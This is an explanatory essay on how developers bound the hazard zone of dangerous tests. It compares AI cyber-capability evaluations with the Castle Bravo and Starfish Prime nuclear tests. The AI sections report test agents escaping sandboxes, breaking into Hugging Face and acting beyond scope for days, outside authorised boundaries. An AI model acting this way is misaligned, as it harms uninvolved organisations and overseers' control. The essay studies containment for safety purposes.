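# How Reliably Developers Can Bound the Hazard Zone of Dangerous Capability Tests

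## What it means to bound a dangerous test

A dangerous test is one whose effects can harm people or systems that have no part in it. Governments have exploded nuclear devices to measure their yield, and researchers have released pathogens on remote ranges and islands to learn how they spread. More recently, AI companies and government institutes have had AI models try to break into computer systems to see whether they can. Before any such test, someone has to decide how far its effects can reach and keep uninvolved people and systems outside that range.

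Testers must set the boundary of the hazard zone before the test, but the right boundary depends on how powerful the tested thing is, which the test is meant to find out. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, planned around a predicted yield that the bomb far exceeded. AI developers face the same problem. Safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of", according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A mistake can also affect others besides the testers, since an evaluation can harm organisations that do not train, evaluate or host the model, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*.

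The hazard zone of a test is the area, or the set of people and systems, that its effects can reach. The boundary is the line testers draw and enforce, intending it to enclose the hazard zone. Source strength is how much harm the tested thing can do at its origin, such as a bomb's yield, a pathogen's infectiousness or a model's capability. A pathway is any route by which an effect can travel from the test to something outside it, such as wind, an infected traveller or a network connection. Containment is the set of measures that keep effects inside the boundary. Testers can look up the boundary on a map or network diagram, but they can only estimate the hazard zone, and they often learn its true extent when something outside the boundary is harmed.

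### Four questions behind every boundary

Anyone who draws a boundary around a dangerous test has answered four questions, at least implicitly: how strong the source of the hazard is, by which pathways its effects can travel, who or what lies outside the boundary, and how soon the testers would notice a crossing and be able to stop it.

How far an error about source strength moves the edge of the hazard zone depends on the hazard. The distance at which a blast wave still has a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so designers who underestimate a bomb's yield eightfold underestimate that distance only twofold. Infection doesn't follow this rule, because one infected person who leaves the area can start an outbreak anywhere. For AI models, no formula converts a test score into the number of systems a model could reach.

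Pathways are harder to bound than strength in one respect, because testers can close only the pathways they have thought of. Extra distance allows for an underestimated yield, but not for a route that nobody listed. With AI, an increase in source strength can also open a new pathway in an unchanged environment, because a stronger model may find a flaw in a barrier that stopped a weaker one. This happened in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month.

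Bounding a test also involves identifying who outside it could be affected. A safety officer can count the households in a valley, but would find it harder to count the ships that might enter a stretch of ocean. If a model under test has an open internet connection, it could affect almost any connected machine, and the owners would not know about the test.

Quick detection can make up for errors in the other answers, but only where stopping the test still helps. An explosion, for example, can't be stopped halfway. Testers can end an AI test in seconds, but Lu gives two reasons for caution. Programs the model started or work it delegated may continue after the model stops, and shutdown may not undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information that has already got out. Noticing a problem also takes time. In July 2026, staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British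 government body that tests new models, contained one test within about an hour of an alert, but the models' unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### What happens in a dangerous-capability evaluation

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether such a model can do something harmful, such as break into computer systems. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. By that standard, a skill is dangerous only when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not give anyone the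 centrifuges needed to do it.

Companies use test results to help decide how much protection the next stage of work needs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent evaluation organisation METR, compares companies' safety policies. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk without new protections, and the companies check evaluation results against them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, regardless of its release plans. Estimates of a model's capability can change during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports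 that in 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion and preliminary evidence that its unfinished Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Many evaluations give the model little ability to act directly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such design for biological weapons risk. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without access to a model, and the evaluation measures how much the model raises their success rate. The model only gives advice, and the novices carry out the simulated steps.

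Cyber evaluations are different because the model acts as an agent. It uses tools such as a command line or a browser over many steps, reading the result of each step before taking the next. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The agent works inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the tester's other systems, often by means of a virtual machine.

A common exercise is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated target. Anthropic's version gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that the "flag" is on another machine on the network. The model must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic began this testing in February 2025 with 40 challenges. By July 2026, when it checked past runs for cases in which a model might have reached the internet, it had 141,006 runs to review.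 A cyber range is a more elaborate setting that simulates a whole network for security exercises.

Every such exercise has a scope, the targets and actions that the test permits. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the scope of AISI's July exercise. The agents were to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. Their instructions identified the networks they could attack and listed several systems as off limits. AISI meant to authorise actions only inside the simulated range. But the agents also had a live internet connection, and nobody had told them explicitly how they could use it.

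The instructions in that example state the test's scope, but something else has to enforce it, such as a network rule that blocks traffic to outside addresses whatever the agent tries. In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, cautioned testers in *Securing AI testing environments* against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. The agency treats a test as higher-risk if the model has access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, or if the testers have reduced its safeguards, and AISI's exercise met both conditions.

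Another reason a written scope is weak protection is that agents can change their strategy during a test. When ordinary software fails a test case, a programmer changes it and tests it again. Lu observes that an agent can go through this loop many times within a single run: it plans again, picks up another tool, searches somewhere else or hands part of the job to another agent. Testers usually specify the goal and leave the method open because they want to see what the model comes up with. If the intended route is blocked, a connection to the real internet becomes useful for the task. The test itself therefore gives the agent a reason to cross the boundary, and a harder task can strengthen that reason.

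### Why testers remove safeguards and add realism

Companies release frontier models with safeguards, the filters and monitors that block or flag dangerous use. Testers often switch these off in capability tests, because a model that refuses to attack a system, or whose output a filter blocks, gets a low score regardless of its ability. To estimate maximal capability, OpenAI runs its cyber evaluation without the filters it uses in public products. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers need to know how much harm someone could do with unrestricted access to a model, because adversaries can get past safeguards.

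Testing a model "without safeguards" can mean more than one thing. The Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents ran without the usual filters and monitoring but kept the safety training built into the model. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. The difference matters because the training may still restrain a model when the filters are off, though nobody should count on it.

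Even with everything switched off, completing a task shows only that a model can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such results lower bounds on capability. In a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI also describes any one-time result from its own tests as a lower bound, because better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep appearing. Testers need an upper bound to draw a safe boundary. A long record of earlier tests reduces the uncertainty but never quite establishes that upper bound.

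Outside testers may be in an even worse position than developers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can reduce the rigour of their work and the confidence it deserves. They propose three levels of access, ranging from black-box use with minimal information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. An evaluator near the lowest level has to bound the test while knowing less about the model than the developer does.

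Testers want realism for much the same reason that they leave out the filters. Human attackers have internet access, so AISI gave it to its agents, both to let them download tools and to approximate what a capable attacker could do. Test environments also imitate the details of real companies and networks. This realism improves the measurement, but Anthropic notes that it also means a real-looking target is not a clear sign to the model that it has left the simulation.

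The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real-world use. A perfectly sealed test will miss them. CSIS argues, in effect, that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and, after the containment failures of 2026, should not try to. The case for removing filters seems stronger than the case for an open connection, because it is hard to see how else testers could measure what a model can do without its filters, whereas they can often provide tools through a restricted channel. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

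Both choices make containment harder. Filters that block attacks on a customer's system would also block attacks from inside a test, and Anthropic believes that its public safeguards would have stopped the behaviour it found. Once they are off, containment depends entirely on the outer barriers. Anthropic writes that running without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

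### What "reliably" could mean

In the most obvious sense, a boundary is reliable if it seldom fails. AISI found actions beyond the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real systems in six of its 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. The gap between those rates is weak evidence of which organisation drew better boundaries, because AISI's figure comes from a single exercise with internet access deliberately enabled, while Anthropic's covers a large and mixed collection of evaluations. It is also unclear what to count as a failure. If a sandbox has an open connection that its operators believe is closed, containment has failed in every run there, including those in which the agent never tried the connection.

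The frequency of boundary failures doesn't measure their severity, since it counts a fallout cloud that drifts slightly past the line over empty sea the same as one that covers an inhabited island. For AI tests, the natural measure of severity is how many outside people and systems were affected and what happened to them, which has no fixed relation to how far the model got technically. AISI found no real-world harm from its ten runs, but judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on the vigilance of people outside.

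In a third sense, bounding a test means that the testers can tell, at the time, whether the boundary is holding. A boundary that fails one time in a hundred, with an alarm each time, may be preferable to one that fails half as often without one. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April 2026 but came to light only in the review that began on 23 July, and until then the company would have believed that its tests were sealed.

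The historical record can help more with the second and third of these than with the first. The five nuclear and biological cases that follow, from Castle Bravo in 1954 to the escape of a rabbit virus in Australia in 1995, were chosen because something went wrong in each. They can show how a boundary fails, how far off it was and how long the testers took to find out. They cannot give a failure rate, because the sample excludes tests whose boundaries held.

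## The Castle Bravo nuclear test, 1954

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as part of a Pacific trust territory. The test, called Bravo, was the first of six in Operation Castle, a series intended to turn experimental hydrogen bombs into usable weapons. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons of TNT, but the measured yield was 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents. Bravo is still the largest nuclear explosion the United States has set off. Its fallout, the radioactive debris that fell from the cloud, reached people more than 100 miles away the same day.

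The testers underestimated the bomb's yield, and they also misjudged how the debris would travel, in a way that would have been wrong even at the predicted yield. The most detailed account of both mistakes is *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the book defends the task force on most points, so its criticisms of the task force carry some weight.

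### The yield

The designers wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the bomb's fuel would be inert. Exactly how they came to miscalculate was still secret in 2014, according to the National Security Archive.

The task force also had a maximum yield to plan with. Los Alamos sent it by radiotelegram on 18 February, eleven days before the shot, at the request of the task force's scientific staff. The laboratory described it as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle and Ristvet write that this maximum could have been as large as 15 megatons. The policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. The scientists closest to the bomb evidently disagreed about how far the yield could exceed the estimate. The previous December, William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had told planners to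 set aircraft distances by his own guess at an upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. This may have saved lives on the day. J. Carson Mark, who headed theoretical design at Los Alamos, had speculated only that the yield might be 20 per cent higher than estimated.

Blast distance scales with the cube root of yield, so a yield 2.5 times the prediction widens the blast zone by only about 36 per cent. The task force's larger ships waited 30 miles from the bomb, and the blast pressure that planners expected there would have reached about 41 miles. The same pressure would have reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll whose nearest islands are 110 miles from the site, only if the yield had been almost 50 times the prediction.

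The rest of the series provides a small record of how well the designers could predict yields. The measured yields below come from the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation CASTLE* (1981). The predictions come from the February 1954 schedule, except for Yankee, for which the planners substituted a different device and gave a new figure in April. The last column shows the estimated gamma dose from each shot to a person living on Rongelap throughout, in roentgens (R), a unit of radiation exposure. These estimates are based on aerial surveys reproduced by Kunkle and Ristvet. The task force normally allowed its own people 3.9 R for the whole operation, and acute radiation sickness starts somewhere above 100 R.

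| Shot | Date (1954) | Predicted yield | Measured yield | Measured ÷ predicted | Dose at Rongelap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 1 March | 6 Mt | 15 Mt | 2.5 | 180 R |
| Romeo | 27 March | 4 Mt | 11 Mt | 2.75 | 11 R |
| Koon | 7 April | 1 Mt | 0.11 Mt | 0.11 | 6 R |
| Union | 26 April | 3–4 Mt | 6.9 Mt | 1.7–2.3 | 3.4 R |
| Yankee | 5 May | 9.5 Mt | 13.5 Mt | 1.4 | 1.7 R |
| Nectar | 14 May | 1.8 Mt | 1.69 Mt | 0.94 | 0.3 R |

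Four of the six shots exceeded their predicted yields, one came close, and one fell short by a factor of nine. After Bravo, the planners raised several of their predictions. The new figures were more accurate for Romeo (8 megatons) and Union (5 to 10 megatons), but the planners also raised Koon to 1.5 megatons, which increased the error in what was already the worst prediction of the series. The four overshoots may share a cause, so counting them as independent errors would be a mistake.

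Even so, a margin of about 40 per cent on the blast radius would have covered every shot in the series. No comparable rule would have worked for fallout, because the doses in the last column are barely related to the yields. Koon, the failed shot, left more radiation at Rongelap than Yankee, which was over 120 times as powerful. The winds and the surface under the bomb differed from shot to shot. Bravo and Koon were on land, where an explosion sweeps up coral in particles heavy enough to fall quickly. The other four were on barges, partly because the task force hoped to reduce local fallout.

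### Why the fallout forecast failed

The forecast for Bravo relied on one earlier test, Mike, a 10.4-megaton device that the United States exploded at nearby Eniwetok Atoll in November 1952. The planners knew nothing about fallout from explosions of that size, so they put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, on a ship for three days. They also studied whether the shot could trigger a tsunami or cool the climate, as physicists before the 1945 Trinity test had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Mike caused no tsunami or cooling, and its fallout seemed slight because surveys accounted for only about 5 per cent of its debris.

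A popular explanation was that the cloud had carried the debris into the stratosphere, above about 60,000 feet, where it would stay until it had dispersed and lost most of its radioactivity. But nobody had found the missing 95 per cent. In December 1953, more than two months before Bravo, scientists at a meeting on worldwide fallout concluded that no existing measurement would have detected Mike's debris if it had come down. Kunkle and Ristvet call this conclusion very important and note that it came more than a year after Mike.

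The task force did not treat stratospheric trapping as proven. Its weather officer wanted to relax the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands, but the task force kept it. The forecasters still left the top of the cloud out of their calculation, because they reasoned that anything falling from the stratosphere at the usual 5,000 feet an hour would take more than 12 hours to land and would by then be too weak and scattered to hurt anyone. They modelled the source of the fallout as a cylinder 15 miles across, reaching from the reef to the base of the stratosphere.

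They then added three safety margins to this model. They counted fallout for 12 hours, although past experience suggested 6. They included particles down to 70 micrometres instead of 100, which doubled the exclusion area. They also widened the forecast area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10.

The actual cloud rose past 115,000 feet in about five minutes. After ten minutes, its head was 75 miles across and still spreading, and debris was already falling from its base. Some of the particles that landed were half a millimetre across or larger, too heavy to stay up. The source of the fallout was therefore about 100 miles wide, and none of the three margins had allowed for that. Kunkle and Ristvet extend the edge of the original forecast area by 40 to 50 miles, roughly the extra radius of the cloud, and the enlarged area includes Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll of Rongerik.

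Reconstructions differ on which part of the cloud produced most of the fallout. A Navy laboratory's reconstruction attributes about 90 per cent of the fallout to the head of the cloud and puts the inhabited islands at the edge of a very wide pattern. An Air Force reconstruction attributes 80 per cent of the radioactivity to the narrow stem below and puts the islands in the middle of a thin band. Both fit the readings from the islands reasonably well, since hardly anyone had measured the ocean in between. The difference matters for assigning blame, because a small change in the wind could decide who was hit by a thin band from the stem, whereas fallout from a cloud head 100 miles wide would mean the forecasters' model of the source was at fault.

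Kunkle and Ristvet favor the Navy version, mainly because water samples taken after the Yankee shot showed a wide pattern, and aircraft that flew through similar clouds in 1956 measured dose rates five to ten times higher in the head than in the stem. This seems persuasive, though the evidence comes from shots other than Bravo.

Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the inhabited atolls would have been contaminated even if Bravo had exploded at its predicted yield, because a smaller explosion would still have made a very large cloud. They cite the 6.9-megaton Union test, whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. They call this not greatly different from Bravo, which understates the difference, since Bravo's cloud was 75 miles wide. Union also left only 3.4 R at Rongelap, though yield may not explain all of that difference because Union was detonated on a barge and on a different day. The comparison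 shows that some fallout would probably have reached the atolls at the predicted yield, but not that it would have been enough to make people ill.

Doctors and radiation officers estimated that the villagers on Rongelap received about 130 R before they left. If the dose had scaled with yield alone, a 6-megaton Bravo would have given them about 52 R, which is thirteen times the task force's limit but below the level that usually causes acute radiation sickness. This rough calculation suggests that the villagers were still there when the fallout arrived because the forecast was wrong, and that the excess yield accounts for much of how badly they suffered.

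### The winds and the decision to fire

According to the official record of the weather briefing, at midnight, less than seven hours before the shot, forecasters expected the winds between 20,000 and 55,000 feet to carry debris north-east, clear of the inhabited atolls. The air between 5,000 and 15,000 feet was nearly calm. To be pessimistic, they assumed a 10-knot wind from the west at 10,000 feet, which made the combined winds point towards Rongelap and Rongerik. The commanders discussed Rongelap by name and decided that debris would need 12 to 15 hours to get there, too long for significant fallout to reach it.

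The task force rated the outlook for Bikini itself as unfavourable and moved the smaller and slower ships from at least 30 miles away to at least 50. After a last check at 4:30 it went ahead, and the bomb exploded at 6:45. The equipment had been ready on 27 February, and the winds that day or the next would have been somewhat better, but the task force had orders not to fire before 1 March.

On 31 March Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the press that the wind had failed to follow the predictions. The task force's own leaders rejected this explanation. They found that the important upper winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, in an unlucky direction but within normal forecasting error. Over 110 miles, 10 degrees moves debris about 19 miles sideways. Rongelap Island lay about 40 miles outside the forecast fallout area, so the wind error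 alone could not have carried fallout to the island.

Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer who has represented the people of Bikini, made a more serious accusation at a congressional hearing in 1994. He argued that if the weather was bad enough to move the ships, the testers knew that the islanders were in danger too. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the slow low-level winds endangered only Bikini and the ships near it, and call the idea that the commanders knowingly exposed people "insulting nonsense".

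The briefing record supports this account of what the commanders expected. But it also shows that they knew the combined winds might blow toward Rongelap and relied on the time the debris would take to get there. That reasoning works only if the debris starts near Bikini, and the cloud was 100 miles wide, so some of the debris had a much shorter distance to travel.

### The boundary and the people outside it

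The task force had drawn more than one boundary. The one the United States announced publicly, the Danger Area, was a rectangle about 335 miles from east to west and 150 miles from north to south. It existed mainly to keep foreign observers from learning the bombs' yields and had little to do with fallout. An early plan put its eastern edge just west of Rongelap, which would have cut the islanders off from Ailinginae, the atoll where they fished and gathered breadfruit. The Navy decided that the islanders posed no security threat and moved the edge to just west of Ailinginae.

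Before each shot, the task force calculated a separate exclusion area for radiation and circulated it among its own units. It also searched for passing ships and aircraft in a wedge of ocean extending 500 miles downwind, but people outside the task force could not have used either area to stay safe.

| Place | Distance from the bomb | People | Estimated dose | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailinginae | 90 miles | 18 | 80 R | 3 March |
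| Rongelap | 110–125 miles | 64 | 130 R | 3 March |
| Rongerik (US weather station) | 155 miles | 28 | 78 R | 2 March |
| Utirik | 315 miles | 154 | 17 R | 4 March |
| Ailuk | 315 miles | about 400 | 13 R | no |
| *Lucky Dragon* (fishing boat) | 85 miles | 23 | 290 R | left by itself |

These figures are from Kunkle and Ristvet, except for the dose to the fishing crew, which the National Security Archive takes from later research. They cover radiation from outside the body and exclude the dose from anything people ate, drank or breathed in.

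Accounts differ on how much warning the islanders had. According to the Arms Control Association's *No Promised Land* (2014), neighbouring populations were "neither informed of the tests nor relocated". Kunkle and Ristvet write that the leaders of Rongelap heard in February that tests would take place at Bikini later that year, but that nobody had told the Marshallese what to do if fallout came. When white powder began settling on the village, Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water.

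Many of the Rongelap villagers became nauseous, and their skin and eyes itched and burned. Over the following weeks some lost hair, their blood counts fell, and burns appeared where fallout had stuck to bare skin. Doctors advised against any more radiation exposure for at least 12 years. The United States returned the villagers after three years, when radiation on the island was still about eight times the normal background, a decision that even Kunkle and Ristvet call arguable. *Castle BRAVO at 70*, a later update from the National Security Archive, describes Rongelap as having become uninhabitable.

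The long-term toll is harder to estimate. A survey about 30 years later found thyroid lumps in 37 per cent of the people from Rongelap. Its researchers believed that fallout had also caused lumps on other atolls, because rates were higher closer to Bikini. Kunkle and Ristvet compare the same survey with measured fallout and find no clear increase anywhere but Rongelap, where they accept that Bravo caused harm. They estimate roughly 25 extra cases in total. For cancer, the Nuclear Museum quotes a 2010 estimate by National Cancer Institute experts that fallout might account for up to 1.6 per cent of cases, about 170, among islanders alive between 1948 and 1970. That estimate covers all the American tests in the Marshall Islands, and Bravo's share of it is unknown.

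### How the testers and the world found out

The only automatic radiation monitor in the path of the fallout was at the weather station on Rongerik. It began to register fallout at 13:18 on the day of the test, and by 14:50 radiation had exceeded its maximum reading of 0.1 R an hour. The average reading in Rongelap village was still 1.4 R an hour the following evening, fourteen times that maximum.

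The weather station's message reached the command ship at about 16:00. The staff there doubted it, partly because the men at Rongerik had no training with the monitor and partly because the staff believed a tracking aircraft had just reported clean air in that area. They had inferred the aircraft's position from its flight plan and the time elapsed, but it had changed its route and never gone near Rongerik. That evening a second aircraft found contamination, and the commanders requested two urgent survey flights, but mistakes in the ship's radio room delayed both requests by about 12 hours.

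Kunkle and Ristvet concede that by 21:00 on the day of the test the command had enough information to deduce that Rongerik, and by inference Rongelap, needed evacuation. It learned how serious the fallout was at about 13:00 the next day, 30 hours after the explosion, and only because a radiation officer had flown to Rongerik and started the evacuation without waiting for orders. A destroyer began taking people off Rongelap on the morning of 3 March, and the evacuation of Utirik began a day later. Because fallout weakens with time, people were exposed to the most radiation during the first hours of the delay.

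The commanders did not evacuate Ailuk, although two ships were available, because they expected its people to receive a lifetime dose of a little under 20 R and thought this would cause no medical problems. Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that an evacuation on 4 March would have cut the dose to a third. They say it can be argued that the decision was wrong, but also note that getting people off Utirik through the surf had been dangerous.

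The world learned of the harm through a fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon* (*Fukuryu Maru*). The boat was outside the Danger Area when Bravo went off, by 14 miles according to the National Security Archive and by roughly 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. Its crew had no warning of the test, and the search aircraft had missed the boat. It reached its home port in Japan on 14 March with 23 sick men and a radioactive catch. The task force first learned of the boat from press reports two days later.

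By then the AEC had issued a statement about the test, but it had planned to announce the evacuation of the islanders only if it had to. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, had objected because he worried about giving "the impression that we are being furtive". Strauss privately suggested that the *Lucky Dragon* was a Soviet spy ship. The Japanese authorities investigated the crew at the US embassy's request and found no communist connections.

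The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some of the task force's doctors blamed infection from repeated blood transfusions more than radiation, while the National Security Archive cites liver ailments possibly aggravated by radiation. Even if the doctors were right, the testers still seem responsible, since Kuboyama would not have needed the transfusions without the fallout. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and the other tests.

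The US Pacific command also enlarged the exclusion area tenfold, from 57,000 square miles to 570,000. If yield had been the only error, the blast area would have needed to grow by only about 84 per cent under the cube-root rule.

### Whether the testers should have known

Some critics suspect more than negligence. In *Remembering Castle Bravo*, an article from the campaign group Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Hughes argues that recently declassified documents cast doubt on the claim that the exposure was an accident. Others have pointed to Project 4.1, the medical study of the exposed islanders, which appears in a planning document dated November 1953. Kunkle and Ristvet trace that entry to a slip of paper attached to the document after an official change in April 1954. They find no human study in any plan made before the test.

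The head of the health division at Los Alamos later wrote that the good results on humans had come "purely by luck, good or bad". The remark is ugly, but it doesn't sound like a description of a planned experiment. However, the record has a gap. An early plan called for recording what was said in the radiation office at critical times, but no recordings have turned up. Kunkle and Ristvet themselves raise the possibility that the task force made them and left them out of the record because they reflected badly on its commanders.

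Negligence is harder to judge. Months before Bravo, Navy scientists scaled up the results of a small explosion in Nevada, and their map put the inhabited atolls well outside the hazardous fallout. The Nevada shot was only 1.1 kilotons, and nobody had much confidence in extrapolating from it. After the test Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer who had studied fallout, claimed that such scaling alone would have shown the danger to Rongelap. But his own report of November 1953 had predicted lethal fallout 30 to 50 miles downwind, less than half the distance to Rongelap.

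So the testers probably could not have forecast what happened that morning, but they knew that something like it was possible. The same health official at Los Alamos had warned in 1953 that there could never be "any positive assurance" that fallout would miss inhabited islands. In December General Percy Clarkson, the task force's commander, told the Pacific command that dangerous conditions at populated atolls were a remote possibility. The Pacific command declined to provide ships for an emergency evacuation, and the task force had to rely on its own patrol ships, which were several hours away.

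The task force could have moved the islanders beforehand, as it had moved the people of Ujelang for Mike. It chose not to, partly to save money and partly because Mike had left so little measurable fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet quote the historian Barton Hacker, who calls these the "misleading lessons from MIKE". The planners had treated the failure to find Mike's debris as evidence that the islands were safe.

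## The Starfish Prime high-altitude test, 1962

Starfish Prime's yield was very close to the design figure, but the planners still misjudged how far its effects would reach. The United States exploded the 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific near Johnston Atoll at 11 p.m. Hawaiian time on 8 July 1962, eight years after Castle Bravo. The test was part of a high-altitude series that the United States prepared in a hurry after the Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing.

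A first attempt on 20 June had failed when the rocket's engine stopped after 59 seconds. The safety officer destroyed the missile, and pieces of it, some contaminated with plutonium, fell on and around Johnston Atoll. A cordon around the launch site can protect people from that kind of hazard. When the second missile worked, observers on Johnston heard no sound they could definitely attribute to the explosion. Some hotels in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, reportedly offered rooftop parties for watching the sky light up.

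But the explosion also produced an electromagnetic pulse, which put out street lights in Hawaii, and a belt of trapped electrons around the Earth, which damaged satellites for months.

### What the earlier tests had shown

The United States had exploded six bombs at high altitude in 1958. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016), a review of human effects on the space around the Earth, lists their heights and yields. Two yielded 3.8 megatons each but went off below 80 km. The three Argus shots went off at 200 to 540 km but yielded only 1.7 kilotons each. Starfish Prime was as high as the Argus shots and more than 800 times as powerful, so neither group was a good guide to it.

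The test's own project officers said much the same in a report that August. They described the 1958 shots as "poorly instrumented and hastily executed" and the models based on them as too uncertain to extrapolate confidently to other heights and yields. They gave this as a reason for more tests, but it was also a reason to distrust any advance estimate of what those tests would do.

### The electromagnetic pulse

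A nuclear explosion gives off a burst of gamma rays. When the bomb explodes in space, the rays heading downwards meet almost no air until they are about 30 km above the ground, where they begin to knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, and together they form an electric current that acts like a transmitting antenna and emits an electromagnetic pulse. According to Gombosi and colleagues, the first and strongest part of the pulse peaks after about 10 billionths of a second and lasts about a millionth of a second.

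The pulse can reach any place on the ground from which the explosion would be above the horizon. For a burst at height *h* above an Earth of radius *R*, it can travel *R* arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)) along the ground, or about 2,200 km for a height of 400 km. Honolulu was well within that distance. This distance doesn't depend on the bomb's yield, and the pulse's highest levels on the ground "do not correlate well with device yield" either, according to Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010), in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A safety margin for a larger bomb was therefore little use here, though it would have helped with the blast at Bikini.

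Accounts differ on what people expected. Toby Clairmont, a Hawaiian emergency official quoted in *Electromagnetic Pulse Attack Would Devastate Hawaii* (2017), said that no one expected an effect on Hawaii "because it was 850 miles away". But Clairmont was speaking 55 years later. Crawford (2021), in a newsletter on the history of technology, gives a more plausible account, in which the testers expected a substantial pulse because the bomb would be so high, but few people thought such pulses could do much damage.

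There had been some warning. *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, a chapter of Glasstone and Dolan's handbook on nuclear weapons, attributes unexpected equipment failures at tests in the early 1950s to the pulse, and reports that around 1960 people recognized that civilian systems might be vulnerable.

The pulse was so much stronger than expected that it drove many of the instruments off scale. Physicists could not explain why the first part of the pulse was so short until Conrad Longmire did in 1964. So in 1962 the testers could have calculated where the pulse would reach, but they had no sound theory of how strong it would be there.

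### How much damage the pulse did in Hawaii

The street lights have become the standard example of what such a pulse can do. In the most careful investigation, a Sandia National Laboratories report titled *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, Vittitoe (1989) put the loss at about 30 strings of lights on Oahu, roughly 1 per cent of the lights there. Retellings have exaggerated the damage. A document from the Federation of American Scientists, for example, refers to "major effects on power and telephones in Hawaii".

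A typical string was a loop of about 20 lamps, fed by its own transformer. A fuse made of two small lead disks with a thin plastic washer between them was connected across the transformer. If the voltage rose too high, a spark jumped the gap and melted some of the lead, and the current bypassed the lamps. This happened in every string that failed on the night of the test. No bulbs or other parts broke, and a repairman could file the disks clean and put them back in about five minutes.

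The number of failed streetlights is less certain than the 1 per cent figure suggests. An investigator who went to Honolulu in about 1963 found records of 23 repairs, but the records were incomplete, and the foreman of the repair crews later said that many more strings had failed. A 1967 newspaper article reported about 300 failed lights, whereas 30 strings of 20 lamps would make 600. Any of these counts would be unusual, since a severe storm typically knocked out about four strings.

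Vittitoe also checked whether the pulse was to blame, and found evidence against one rival explanation. In that explanation, the flash triggered the photocells that switched the lights on and off, and the sudden switching overloaded the circuits. However, the photocells had built-in delays of several seconds or more, and an electrical engineer watching from a hillside near Pearl Harbor saw no lights go out.

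It was harder to explain why the pulse had not done more damage. Vittitoe used a calculated peak field of 5,600 volts per metre at Honolulu, probably accurate to within a factor of two. In a simple model of one street's wiring, this field produced about 10,000 volts. Only 1,000 to 1,200 volts were needed to short the fuse, so the result suggested that many more strings of streetlights should have failed. After Vittitoe allowed for a junction in the wires and for the cable leading to the fuse, the estimate fell to 950 volts, just below the threshold, which would fit with only a few strings failing.

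Vittitoe knew the outcome before making these corrections, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The report also says its analysis is not rigorous. It still makes a good case that the pulse caused the failures and was barely strong enough to do so.

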